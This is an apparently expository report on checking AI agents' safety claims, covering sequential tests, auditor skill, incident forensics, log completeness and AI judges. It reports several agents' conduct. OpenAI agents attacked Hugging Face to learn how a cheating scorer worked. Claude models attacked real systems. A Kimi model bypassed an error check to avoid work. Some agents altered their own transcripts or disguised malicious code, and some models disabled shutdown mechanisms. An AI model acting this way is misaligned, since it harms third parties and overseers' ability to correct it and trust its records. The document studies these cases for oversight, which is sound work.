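Critics of these methods point to their lower power. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example with 100 measurements in which a standard fixed test detects a real effect 91% of the time. The most popular sequential test detects it 79% of the time if the size of the effect is known in advance, and 47% if the size has to be estimated from the data. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, give an example in which power falls from 90% to 44%, and estimate that existing methods often need nearly twice as much data to match a fixed test.

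Both papers argue that the loss is avoidable. Koning and van Meer start with a fixed test and, after each observation, calculate the probability that the test will end in rejection if the null hypothesis is true. They prove that a validator can stop at any time and report this probability, and that if she continues to the planned end, she gets exactly the result of the fixed test.

The fixed test rejects "at least 5%" after 59 clean runs. After 40 clean runs, an agent with a 5% rate has a 38% chance (0.95^19) of completing the other 19 cleanly. The validator hasn't rejected the claim yet, but she can stop there and start a different test, perhaps on other tasks, with a threshold of 38% instead of 5%. The overall risk of wrongly rejecting the claim remains below 5%.

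In this example, though, the version that needs no extra runs means staking everything. A single violation reduces the 38% to zero and leaves her with nothing to continue with. The more cautious bet takes 14 more runs but protects against this, and I expect most validators would think the extra runs worthwhile.

Holmes and Walker allow a test to reject the null hypothesis early, once that probability passes a high threshold. They found that this requires at most about 2% more data than the fixed test, and that when the null hypothesis is false, it typically saves 20% to 25% on average. When they reanalysed a stroke trial with 19,397 patients, their method reached the trial's conclusion after 7 months of a 15-month analysis. But the validator must still set a maximum number of observations in advance, so the method suits a test campaign better than an open-ended customer log.

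Power at a fixed sample size matters less when a log keeps growing. *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* (2023) notes that tests that can be stopped at any time typically have a power of 1, meaning they will eventually catch a false claim if the data keep coming. Being able to stop at any time can also reduce the average amount of data needed. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), a sequential test had 73% power after 2,676 observations, compared with 95% for the fixed-size test. But when the experimenter could stop before or after that point, the sequential test needed fewer observations on average and missed fewer real effects.

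### Who audits the auditor?

The objection that these audits depend on a competent auditor is harder to answer. Valid statistics protect the developer from false alarms, but an auditor who looks in the wrong places can still miss unsafe behaviour and leave the public unprotected. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that a valid betting method can have no power. An auditor who never bets, for example, will never raise a false alarm but will also never catch an unsafe system.

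Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that when their weaker auditors passed a failing model, the result was mathematically correct, since the model had passed those audits, but readers could easily have mistaken it for proof of robustness. They cite a concern that badly designed attempts to provoke failures amount to "security theater". Vadlamani and colleagues add that if the auditor is an AI model, someone has to audit that model too.

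Defenders can reply that only a pass depends on the auditor's skill. If an incompetent auditor's stake reaches 20, her evidence against the system is as good as a skilled auditor's, provided that she drew and labelled the cases properly. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining experts' hunches, which help when there are few cases, with a systematic search that would eventually find what the experts overlooked.

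The paper leaves measuring an auditor's skill to future work. Researchers could measure it by planting failures of known size in a test system, as the paper did with chemistry, and publishing how many cases the auditor needed to find them. A pass from that auditor would then be much stronger evidence, although real failures may be harder to find than planted ones.

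## The case for investigating individual incidents

An auditor who finds a failure mode learns that an agent goes wrong on certain tasks, but not why, and the reason can matter more than the number of failures. If a coding agent deleted a customer's file because it mistook the file for its own, the developer can label files more clearly or block deletions until the user agrees. But an agent that deleted the file knowing the user had not approved may look for a way around the block. The violation rate could be the same in both cases. People who favour investigating individual incidents therefore think that a validator often learns most by reconstructing one event closely and testing explanations for it.

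### Six days at OpenAI

Three outside researchers carried out a large investigation of this kind after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid anything. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

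OpenAI gave the investigators over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. For their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 of these transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and the investigators revised their report substantially. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

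METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited word-for-word quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. The investigators kept the right to say whether the removals mattered, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators affected some editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

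About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A validator who only counted could record this as 1 incident or as 700 violations, but either count would explain much less than the reconstruction does. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They soon worked out the answers by other means, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

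The transcripts also rule out the most charitable explanation, that the agents thought the attack was part of the assignment, because the investigators found no agent that had concluded this. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

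These findings rest heavily on AI analysts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that the analysts lied to them. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change.

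An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the attackers, and OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. The investigators could read what the model had written, but they could not rerun it in the same situation with one thing changed to see whether it still attacked. Investigators with no access to a developer have even less to work with. *Incident Investigations*, from the nonprofit Transluce, lists five investigations, all based on agent activity on the public internet, and two of them carry the note "Model and operator unknown".

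### Changing one thing at a time

The main technique of model forensics is rerunning a model under altered conditions, because two explanations that fit the original event equally well will often predict different behaviour under the new conditions. If the coding agent mistook the customer's file for its own, clearly labelling the file as the customer's should stop the deletions, whereas the label should make little difference if the agent didn't care whose file it was.

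*Model Incrimination* sets out a simple procedure. The investigator first reads the model's visible reasoning for possible explanations of its behaviour, without assuming that the reasoning is honest or complete. She then changes the instructions or the environment so that the explanations predict different behaviour, and reruns the model many times.

Aditya and Gerson used this approach to investigate a case of whistleblowing. They asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to improve a fictional company's email to investors. One of the company's files revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding this information to the email. When they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate dropped to 0%.

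So the surveillance material triggered the behaviour, but it was still unclear which aspect of it mattered. The model might have been responding to the ethical problem, the legal risk under securities law or the threat to the investors' money. Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Removing several of the possible reasons together lowered it to about 3%.

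Changing the recipient complicated the moral explanation. A model acting only on ethical grounds should be about as willing to tell a regulator or a reporter as anyone else. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in only 29% when it was going to a reporter and 23% to a regulator. Aditya and Gerson concluded that the recipient's financial stake also mattered. The model's own account would not have revealed how much each motive mattered, because it endorsed many at once and the one it cited most often did not have the largest effect.

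Changing one thing at a time can also mislead. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after the researchers had removed several stronger reasons. An investigator who had tested only the country would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter.

In another case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save a small change. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

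The model may have been avoiding work, or it may have wrongly thought that it should leave the old errors alone. Its rate of cheating fell steadily as the researchers removed errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. It also never advised someone else in the same position to leave the errors, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model does tend towards actions that take less effort.

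The researchers had more difficulty establishing whether the model knew that the user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review. It did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating. This is mildly reassuring, but the model may have recognised the test, or failed to see that a narrow review would help hide its cheating. *Model Incrimination* therefore treats the question as unresolved.

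### Why Claude attacked real systems

After Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reran its models and changed its explanation of the incidents as a result. The test instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures. Claude had kept writing that the internet was a simulation, and Anthropic accepted this as what Claude believed. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

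It now blamed biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, meaning that they tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged that it was dealing with real systems for only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the signs, but mostly didn't while working on the task.

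Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted against outside systems in about 45% of reruns with or without the new evidence. That rate should have fallen sharply if belief in a simulation had been driving the attack. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it was told explicitly that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of those reruns.

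Momentum seems to have played a part. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the assigned task was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The other models went wrong for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one in the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue. An internal research model stopped on its own once it realised that the systems were real, but when Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually carried on attacking. A single transcript shows only one of the things a model might have done, so an investigator who reads it without rerunning it can mistake a chance outcome for the model's typical behaviour.

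These experiments have weaknesses. The reruns began partway through, after the model had misbehaved, and in the longer ones another Claude model simulated responses from the outside world. AI graders labelled most of the results, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. The company was also investigating its own product. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

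### Weighing two explanations

Forensic scientists use the *likelihood ratio* to express how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose a burglar leaves a shoe print in a size that one man in ten wears, and the suspect wears that size. The match was certain if the suspect made the print and had a 10% chance if some other man did, so the ratio is 10. (The multipliers in a betting test are likelihood ratios too.)

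An investigator can apply this to one unapproved deletion. Her two explanations are that the agent knowingly broke the rule and that it made a mistake about whose file it was. She has two pieces of evidence, and the probabilities are her own estimates:

| Evidence | If knowing | If mistaken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's final summary leaves out the deletion | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| In a rerun with the file clearly labelled as the user's, the agent deletes it again | 60% | 10% | 6 |

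The agent's silence about the deletion is weak evidence of a knowing violation, because an agent that thought it had removed its own scratch file would often not mention it either. The rerun is much more informative. If the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives a combined likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a knowing violation.

The investigator still has to multiply the ratio of 9 by the odds she would have given beforehand, so it does not mean that the agent is 90% likely to be guilty. Researchers who look closely at alarming behaviour have often found an innocent cause. For example, some models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once their instructions said clearly that shutdown took priority over finishing the task. If she starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a mistake for this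 reason, the evidence moves her to 3 to 1 in favour of a knowing violation, a probability of 75%. If she starts at 20 to 1, the probability is only 31%. If the agent had left the labelled file alone, the second ratio would have been 40/90, or 0.44, and starting from 3 to 1 she would have put the chance of a knowing violation at about 18%.

The table is the weak point because, although someone can count how many men wear each shoe size, nobody has a large collection of unapproved deletions with known motives. The ratio also compares only the two explanations the investigator thought of. The agent may instead have believed that "tidy up this folder" gave it permission to delete everything, and so deleted a clearly labelled file without knowingly breaking any rule.

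Courts have faced this problem with human experts. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists advising the US president, reviewed methods such as matching fingerprints, bullets and bite marks. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, argued that such a method is not valid until researchers have tested examiners on samples with known answers and measured how often they declare a false match. An examiner's experience and confidence could not replace this testing. PCAST found that fingerprint matching met the standard but bite-mark matching did not. The false match rate for fingerprints could still have been as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another.

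Model forensics does not yet meet this standard either. *Model Incrimination* acknowledges that nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, so it relies on agreement between independent experiments. That is sensible, but experiments can agree because they share a flaw. For example, the model may recognise all of them as tests.

Researchers could measure investigators' error rate by building cases with known answers. They have tried a rough version with two runs in which a model sends money to the wrong person. In one run, they told the model to pay an address that differed from a friend's by a single letter. In the other, the model paid the friend normally, and the researchers then changed the address throughout the record so that the payment looked like an innocent error. An investigator who didn't know which was which should accuse only the first model. With a few hundred such pairs,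 researchers could report how often investigators accuse the wrong model, though real motives may be less clear than planted ones.

### How well AI models investigate

People can't read millions of pages in six days, so AI models will probably do much of this work, and they need testing too. One test used a different message board, which OpenAI's agents had set up on an obscure German wiki. Human researchers had published a report on it together with the logs. The testers took 40 findings from the report and dropped two that the logs alone could not support. They then gave the logs to twelve AI models, asked each to work out what had happened and why, and scored each one mainly by how many of the remaining 38 findings it recovered.

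Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average score of 51.5%, although in several runs it switched to an older Claude model partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Wijk and colleagues had used, scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. An AI judge did the scoring. Its marks were within 0.1 of the testers' marks on 26 of 30 findings (each marked from 0 to 1), but the testers had seen its marks before settling on theirs.

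OpenAI's models were less likely than the others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company. This could have been bias towards OpenAI, so the testers edited the logs to point to Anthropic instead. OpenAI's models still tended not to name a company, and the testers found no significant evidence that they favoured their own developer.

A score of about half is poor for an investigator working alone, but it would be useful in an assistant whose work somebody checks. The test was easier than the real task in one respect, because the models received a fixed set of logs, whereas Wijk and colleagues had to notice that records were missing and ask for them. The test also mostly measured what the models left out. PCAST asked how often an examiner accuses the wrong person, and a count of recovered findings doesn't measure that.

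### Motive and frequency

One of critics' two main objections to incident investigations is that behaviour does not determine motive, because many motives can produce the same action. In the follow-up to Anthropic's incidents, for example, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs in a simulated copy of its scenario, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic suspects that better training explains the improvement. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their behaviour in a real environment could be better or worse.

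Even experts with access to transcripts can disagree about why a model behaved as it did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being evaluated.

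Some researchers also doubt that a model has stable motives in the way a person does. Defenders of model forensics can largely accept this and use "motive" as shorthand for a simple factor that predicts what the model will do across many situations. The claim that Kimi K2 Thinking avoids effort then means that its rate of cheating rises with the amount of work a task requires, which anyone can check. A developer deciding how to prevent the next incident mainly needs such predictions. This reply is weaker if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because the investigator's experiments would then all support the same wrong prediction.

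The other objection, which is correct, is that striking cases don't show how often failures happen. Investigators choose incidents because they are alarming, and even the most detailed reconstruction of one deleted database can't show whether this happens once in a thousand runs or once in a billion. A customer deciding whether to trust an agent with her files needs to know the rate as well.

A validator can use an investigation to decide which runs to count. In its reconstruction, Anthropic identified a combination of conditions that mattered: a live internet connection, mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real, and perhaps no solution within the permitted limits. The validator can then calculate the attack rate for runs that meet those conditions. If the 80% from the simulated copy is roughly right for real systems, a developer whose test environment leaks should expect an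 attack, even if the overall average is low.

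## Whether the log is complete and its violations correctly counted

The five approaches use a log differently, but all of them miss a deletion that the log omits or the judge fails to recognise. The validator therefore has to check whether the log contains everything the agent did, and then whether the judge has labelled those actions correctly.

### What a full log contains

Kirgis and colleagues divide the log of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent received before it acted, including the task, its tools and any standing instructions. The execution is the loop in which the model reasons, issues a command and reads the result, sometimes thousands of times. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grade and the marking guide used to assign it. It can be difficult to work out exactly what the agent saw in a benchmark test, because the task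 comes from the benchmark, the tools from the software around the model and some instructions from the model's provider.

To check the file-deletion promise, the validator needs the agent's commands, the user's messages and a list of the files that existed before the agent started. Without that list, she can't tell the user's files from those the agent created. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes that agents also log permission checks, password use, changes to stored memory and network requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record the plans an agent rejected and how the information it looked up affected its decisions. Much of this can come only from the model's visible reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

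An easy way to find gaps in a log is to try to reconstruct a single case from it. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations regularly pick one recent decision and try to rebuild it from their records within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The file must show the inputs, the outputs, who reviewed the decision, and which model version and instructions were in force. A validator could extend this by repeating the drill on cases drawn at random. If she can rebuild all of 59 cases, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all cases cannot be rebuilt.

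### Who writes the log

Most agent logs come from the harness, the program that runs the model's commands and passes messages between the model and the computer. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Agents have also altered parts of their own transcripts.

A log can be misleading even if nobody tampers with it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one command per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single command, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps of this kind in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected commands never ran, so the gaps would not affect a check of "never deletes". But an agent that had tried to delete a file in one of those replies would wrongly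 pass a check of "never tries to delete".

Logs also lose entries when several processes write to them at once. In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), 9.66% of records silently disappeared with two processes writing and 31.32% with eight.

Developers often respond to doubts about a log by making it tamper-evident. In a hash chain, for example, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that a later change to any entry breaks the chain. This exposes changes to what the harness wrote, but it can't show whether the harness recorded something false or left something out. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its record as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified as intact in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design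 for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered records either. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records, such as turning a failed test into a pass, and gave the originals and the altered copies to readers separately. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but also wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

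### Comparing the log with a second record

Comparing the log with a record that the harness does not control worked much better. Dai and colleagues ran agents in a sandbox that separately recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs that started and the files that changed. A program then looked for entries that appeared in only one record. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. AgentSpy's recordings from outside the agent could also serve as the independent record.

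Dai and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which a program changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the message log. But the sandbox had saved the code that the test program returned when it finished, which still indicated failure. That code revealed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

The evidence comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so it may not carry over to agents that work for days. It also depends on the operator being honest, since whoever runs the sandbox could rewrite the second record. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues compared that record with the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched.

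Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work out what a validator can conclude with and without a second record. Before reading any log, the validator has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

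Yue Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment through a separate permission server. For one email in March, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's log contains no approval. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. The verdict is "undecidable" because the missing log may have contained an approval. The firm's poor record-keeping is a separate finding.

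The agent's log, signed and apparently intact, lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account. If the validator had checked only the signature, she would have missed the fourth email.

Yue Zhao and colleagues prove that no sound rule can return "supported" if the agent could have committed an extra violation without changing any independent record. For example, an agent might send only approved emails in March, or it might also send one without approval and leave it out of its log. The log is the same in both cases, so a validator who has only that log must give the same verdict, and "supported" would be false in the second case.

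The proof assumes that the agent, or the team running it, might hide something. A validator who has good reason to trust the harness can still draw conclusions from its log, but she should state that trust as an assumption. For the file-deletion promise, a backup service's list of missing files could serve as the second record, since it doesn't depend on what the agent logged. The approvals need an independent record too, because if the agent itself writes "user approved", the validator can't check whether the user did.

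### How much missing runs can hide

Suppose an agent completed 10,000 runs last month, the records of 200 are missing, and the other 9,800 contain no violations. The month's violation rate was zero if the missing runs were all clean, and 200 in 10,000, or 2%, if they all contained violations. Without further information, the validator can say only that the rate was between these figures. In general, if m of N runs are missing and k of the others contain violations, the rate lies between k/N and (k + m)/N.

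A validator who ignored the gap and applied the zero-violation formula to the 9,800 clean runs would get an upper bound of 0.031%. The worst case is about 65 times higher, although only 2% of the records are missing. Reading the remaining records more carefully can't lower the worst case. It would stay within a limit of 1 in 1,000 only if at most 10 of the 10,000 records were missing.

The worst case is often far-fetched, so it helps to calculate what violation rate in the missing runs would break the promise. A rate of 0.031% would mean about 3 violations in the 9,800 recorded runs. The month's total would exceed 1 in 1,000 only if the missing runs contained more than 7 others, which is a rate of over 3.5%. Whether that is plausible depends on why the records are missing. A disk failure on one server probably had nothing to do with deletions. But if the agent crashed before its log was saved,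 deleting its own working folder may have caused the crash, and a rate that high would not be surprising.

This calculation also requires knowing that 200 runs are missing. If the log is the only record of the runs, nobody can tell that some are missing. Customers' bills could provide a separate count of runs.

Some records are missing because company policy is to delete them after a set time. If a company deletes its logs after six months and a customer notices after eight that a file is missing, nobody can check the logs to see what happened. Companies have good reason to limit what they keep, because logs contain customers' private data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a need to balance completeness against collecting as little data as possible, and suggests encrypting selected fields and restricting who can read them.

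Redaction can destroy the evidence the validator needs. If a company replaces every file name with the word "removed", she cannot tell whether the file the agent deleted was the one the user approved. Replacing each name with a unique code that stays the same throughout the run would protect the customer and still let her compare the two files.

Selective release is harder to detect. A developer whose agent committed violations in 100 of 10,000 runs could hand over 1,000 genuine, unedited transcripts that contain no violations. Selection can also distort an investigation unintentionally, as METR's investigators found when OpenAI first gave them only transcripts it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A validator should therefore get a list of all the runs and choose which ones to read. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to transcripts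 that a company can't publish.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after release. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result.

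Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26, in the European Commission's text, sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A coding agent that tidies folders probably falls into neither group.

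Even when the duties apply, a company could meet them and still have a log that doesn't show whether the company's claims are true. Yue Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may supply some of this detail, but the European standard on logging was still awaiting approval in September 2026. According to the European Parliament, only one of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems had appeared by October, and it covers quality management.

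### What an imperfect judge does to the count

Now suppose that the log is complete and that 10 of its 10,000 runs contain a violation. The validator uses an AI judge that flags 90% of the runs with a violation (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the clean runs (its specificity). On average, the judge flags 9 of the 10 runs with a violation and about 100 of the 9,990 clean runs. The validator therefore receives about 109 flagged runs, 9 of which contain a violation.

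If she reports the raw count, the violation rate appears to be 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate of 0.1%. The judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this error. It labels 99% of runs correctly, but a useless judge that passed every run would be right 99.9% of the time.

If the validator knows the judge's error rates, she can correct the count. Let θ be the true violation rate, p the share of runs that the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Each flagged run is either a violation that the judge caught or a clean run that it flagged by mistake, so

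p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, p is 0.01089, so the formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge flags clean runs at the same rate as violating ones, so its labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

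### Estimating the judge's error rates

The validator has to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of runs that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of both this sample and the log. They tested it in simulations with a judge whose sensitivity was 90% and specificity 70%, using 1,000 cases labelled only by the judge and 200 also labelled by people. Intervals based on the raw count almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

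The correction works much less well for rare violations, because a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate greatly. For the same 109 flagged runs, the estimated violation rate is 0.21%, twice the true rate, if the validator believes the judge's specificity is 99.1% instead of 99%. If she believes it is 98.9%, the estimate falls slightly below zero.

To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 clean runs, nearly four times as many runs as the log contains. With a more realistic sample of 1,000 clean runs and 100 violations, Lee and colleagues' interval would extend from zero to about 0.8%, so it would not show that the agent meets even a limit of 1 violation in 200 runs (0.5%).

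These samples can be small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. Human labels for 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94, and the study used these figures to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Three false flags in 94 are compatible with an underlying false-flag rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. That may be good enough for a common feature, but not nearly good enough for a violation that occurs in 1 run in 1,000.

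Lee and colleagues also compare the corrected AI count with an estimate from human labels alone on a random sample of runs. They assume that both methods use the same number of human labels and that the supply of AI labels is unlimited. When sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the AI count is more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. When both are 99%, that range widens to between about 1% and 99%. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two replies, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough to beat human labels alone at any true rate. One judge was good enough on an easier benchmark.

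For rare violations, the best approach is usually to have a person read every flagged run. In the example, that means reading 109 transcripts, discarding 100 and keeping 9, after which the judge's specificity no longer affects the count. If the judge flags 90% of violations, dividing 9 by 0.9 gives the correct total of 10.

Kirgis and colleagues give similar advice, but they begin by asking the analyst to decide what she wants to establish from the log, because the burden of proof depends on it. A search for dangerous incidents, such as deleted databases, mainly needs a judge that misses none. To predict how an agent will perform in real use, the analyst needs a judge that is right about as often as its labels imply. If she wants to show that one behaviour causes another, both missed cases and false flags can bias her estimate.

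Their other three principles apply whatever the aim. The analyst should confirm that the log contains the parts she needs, since a judge can't recognise a broken instruction if the instruction is missing from the log. She should check the judge's labels against human labels on transcripts she did not use to develop the judge's marking guide. She should also compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs before estimating its effect.

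### Violations that the judge misses

Reading every flagged run doesn't help with the violations that the judge passed. If the judge catches a share s of violations, a run produces a confirmed violation with probability s × p instead of p. The zero-violation formula becomes

(1 − s × p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s.

The upper bound on the violation rate is the usual one divided by the judge's sensitivity, the share of violations it catches. With 1,000 runs and no confirmed violations, the bound is 0.3% if the judge catches every violation. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.6%, and the validator would need 2,000 runs to get back to 0.3%.

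Missing log entries also hide violations. If each violation leaves a single entry and the log loses 31.32% of entries at random, as in the test with eight processes, even a perfect judge can catch only about 69% of violations. The upper bound on the violation rate then rises by nearly half.

Sensitivity is hard to measure for rare violations because there are few real examples. The validator can plant some, for instance by editing transcripts so that the agent deletes a file without approval. If she plants 10 and the judge catches them all, its sensitivity could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. To allow for this, she would raise the bound for 1,000 runs from 0.3% to 0.4%. Planted violations may also be easier to recognise than real ones, particularly if the person who planted them also wrote the judge's instructions.

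She can also read a random sample of the 9,891 runs that the judge passed in the example. If she reads 300 and finds no violations, the rest could still contain nearly 100, ten times as many as the whole log really has. A better use of her time may be to run a very different judge, such as a program that compares the folder before and after each run, and see whether it finds deletions that the AI judge passed.

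### Choosing which runs people should label

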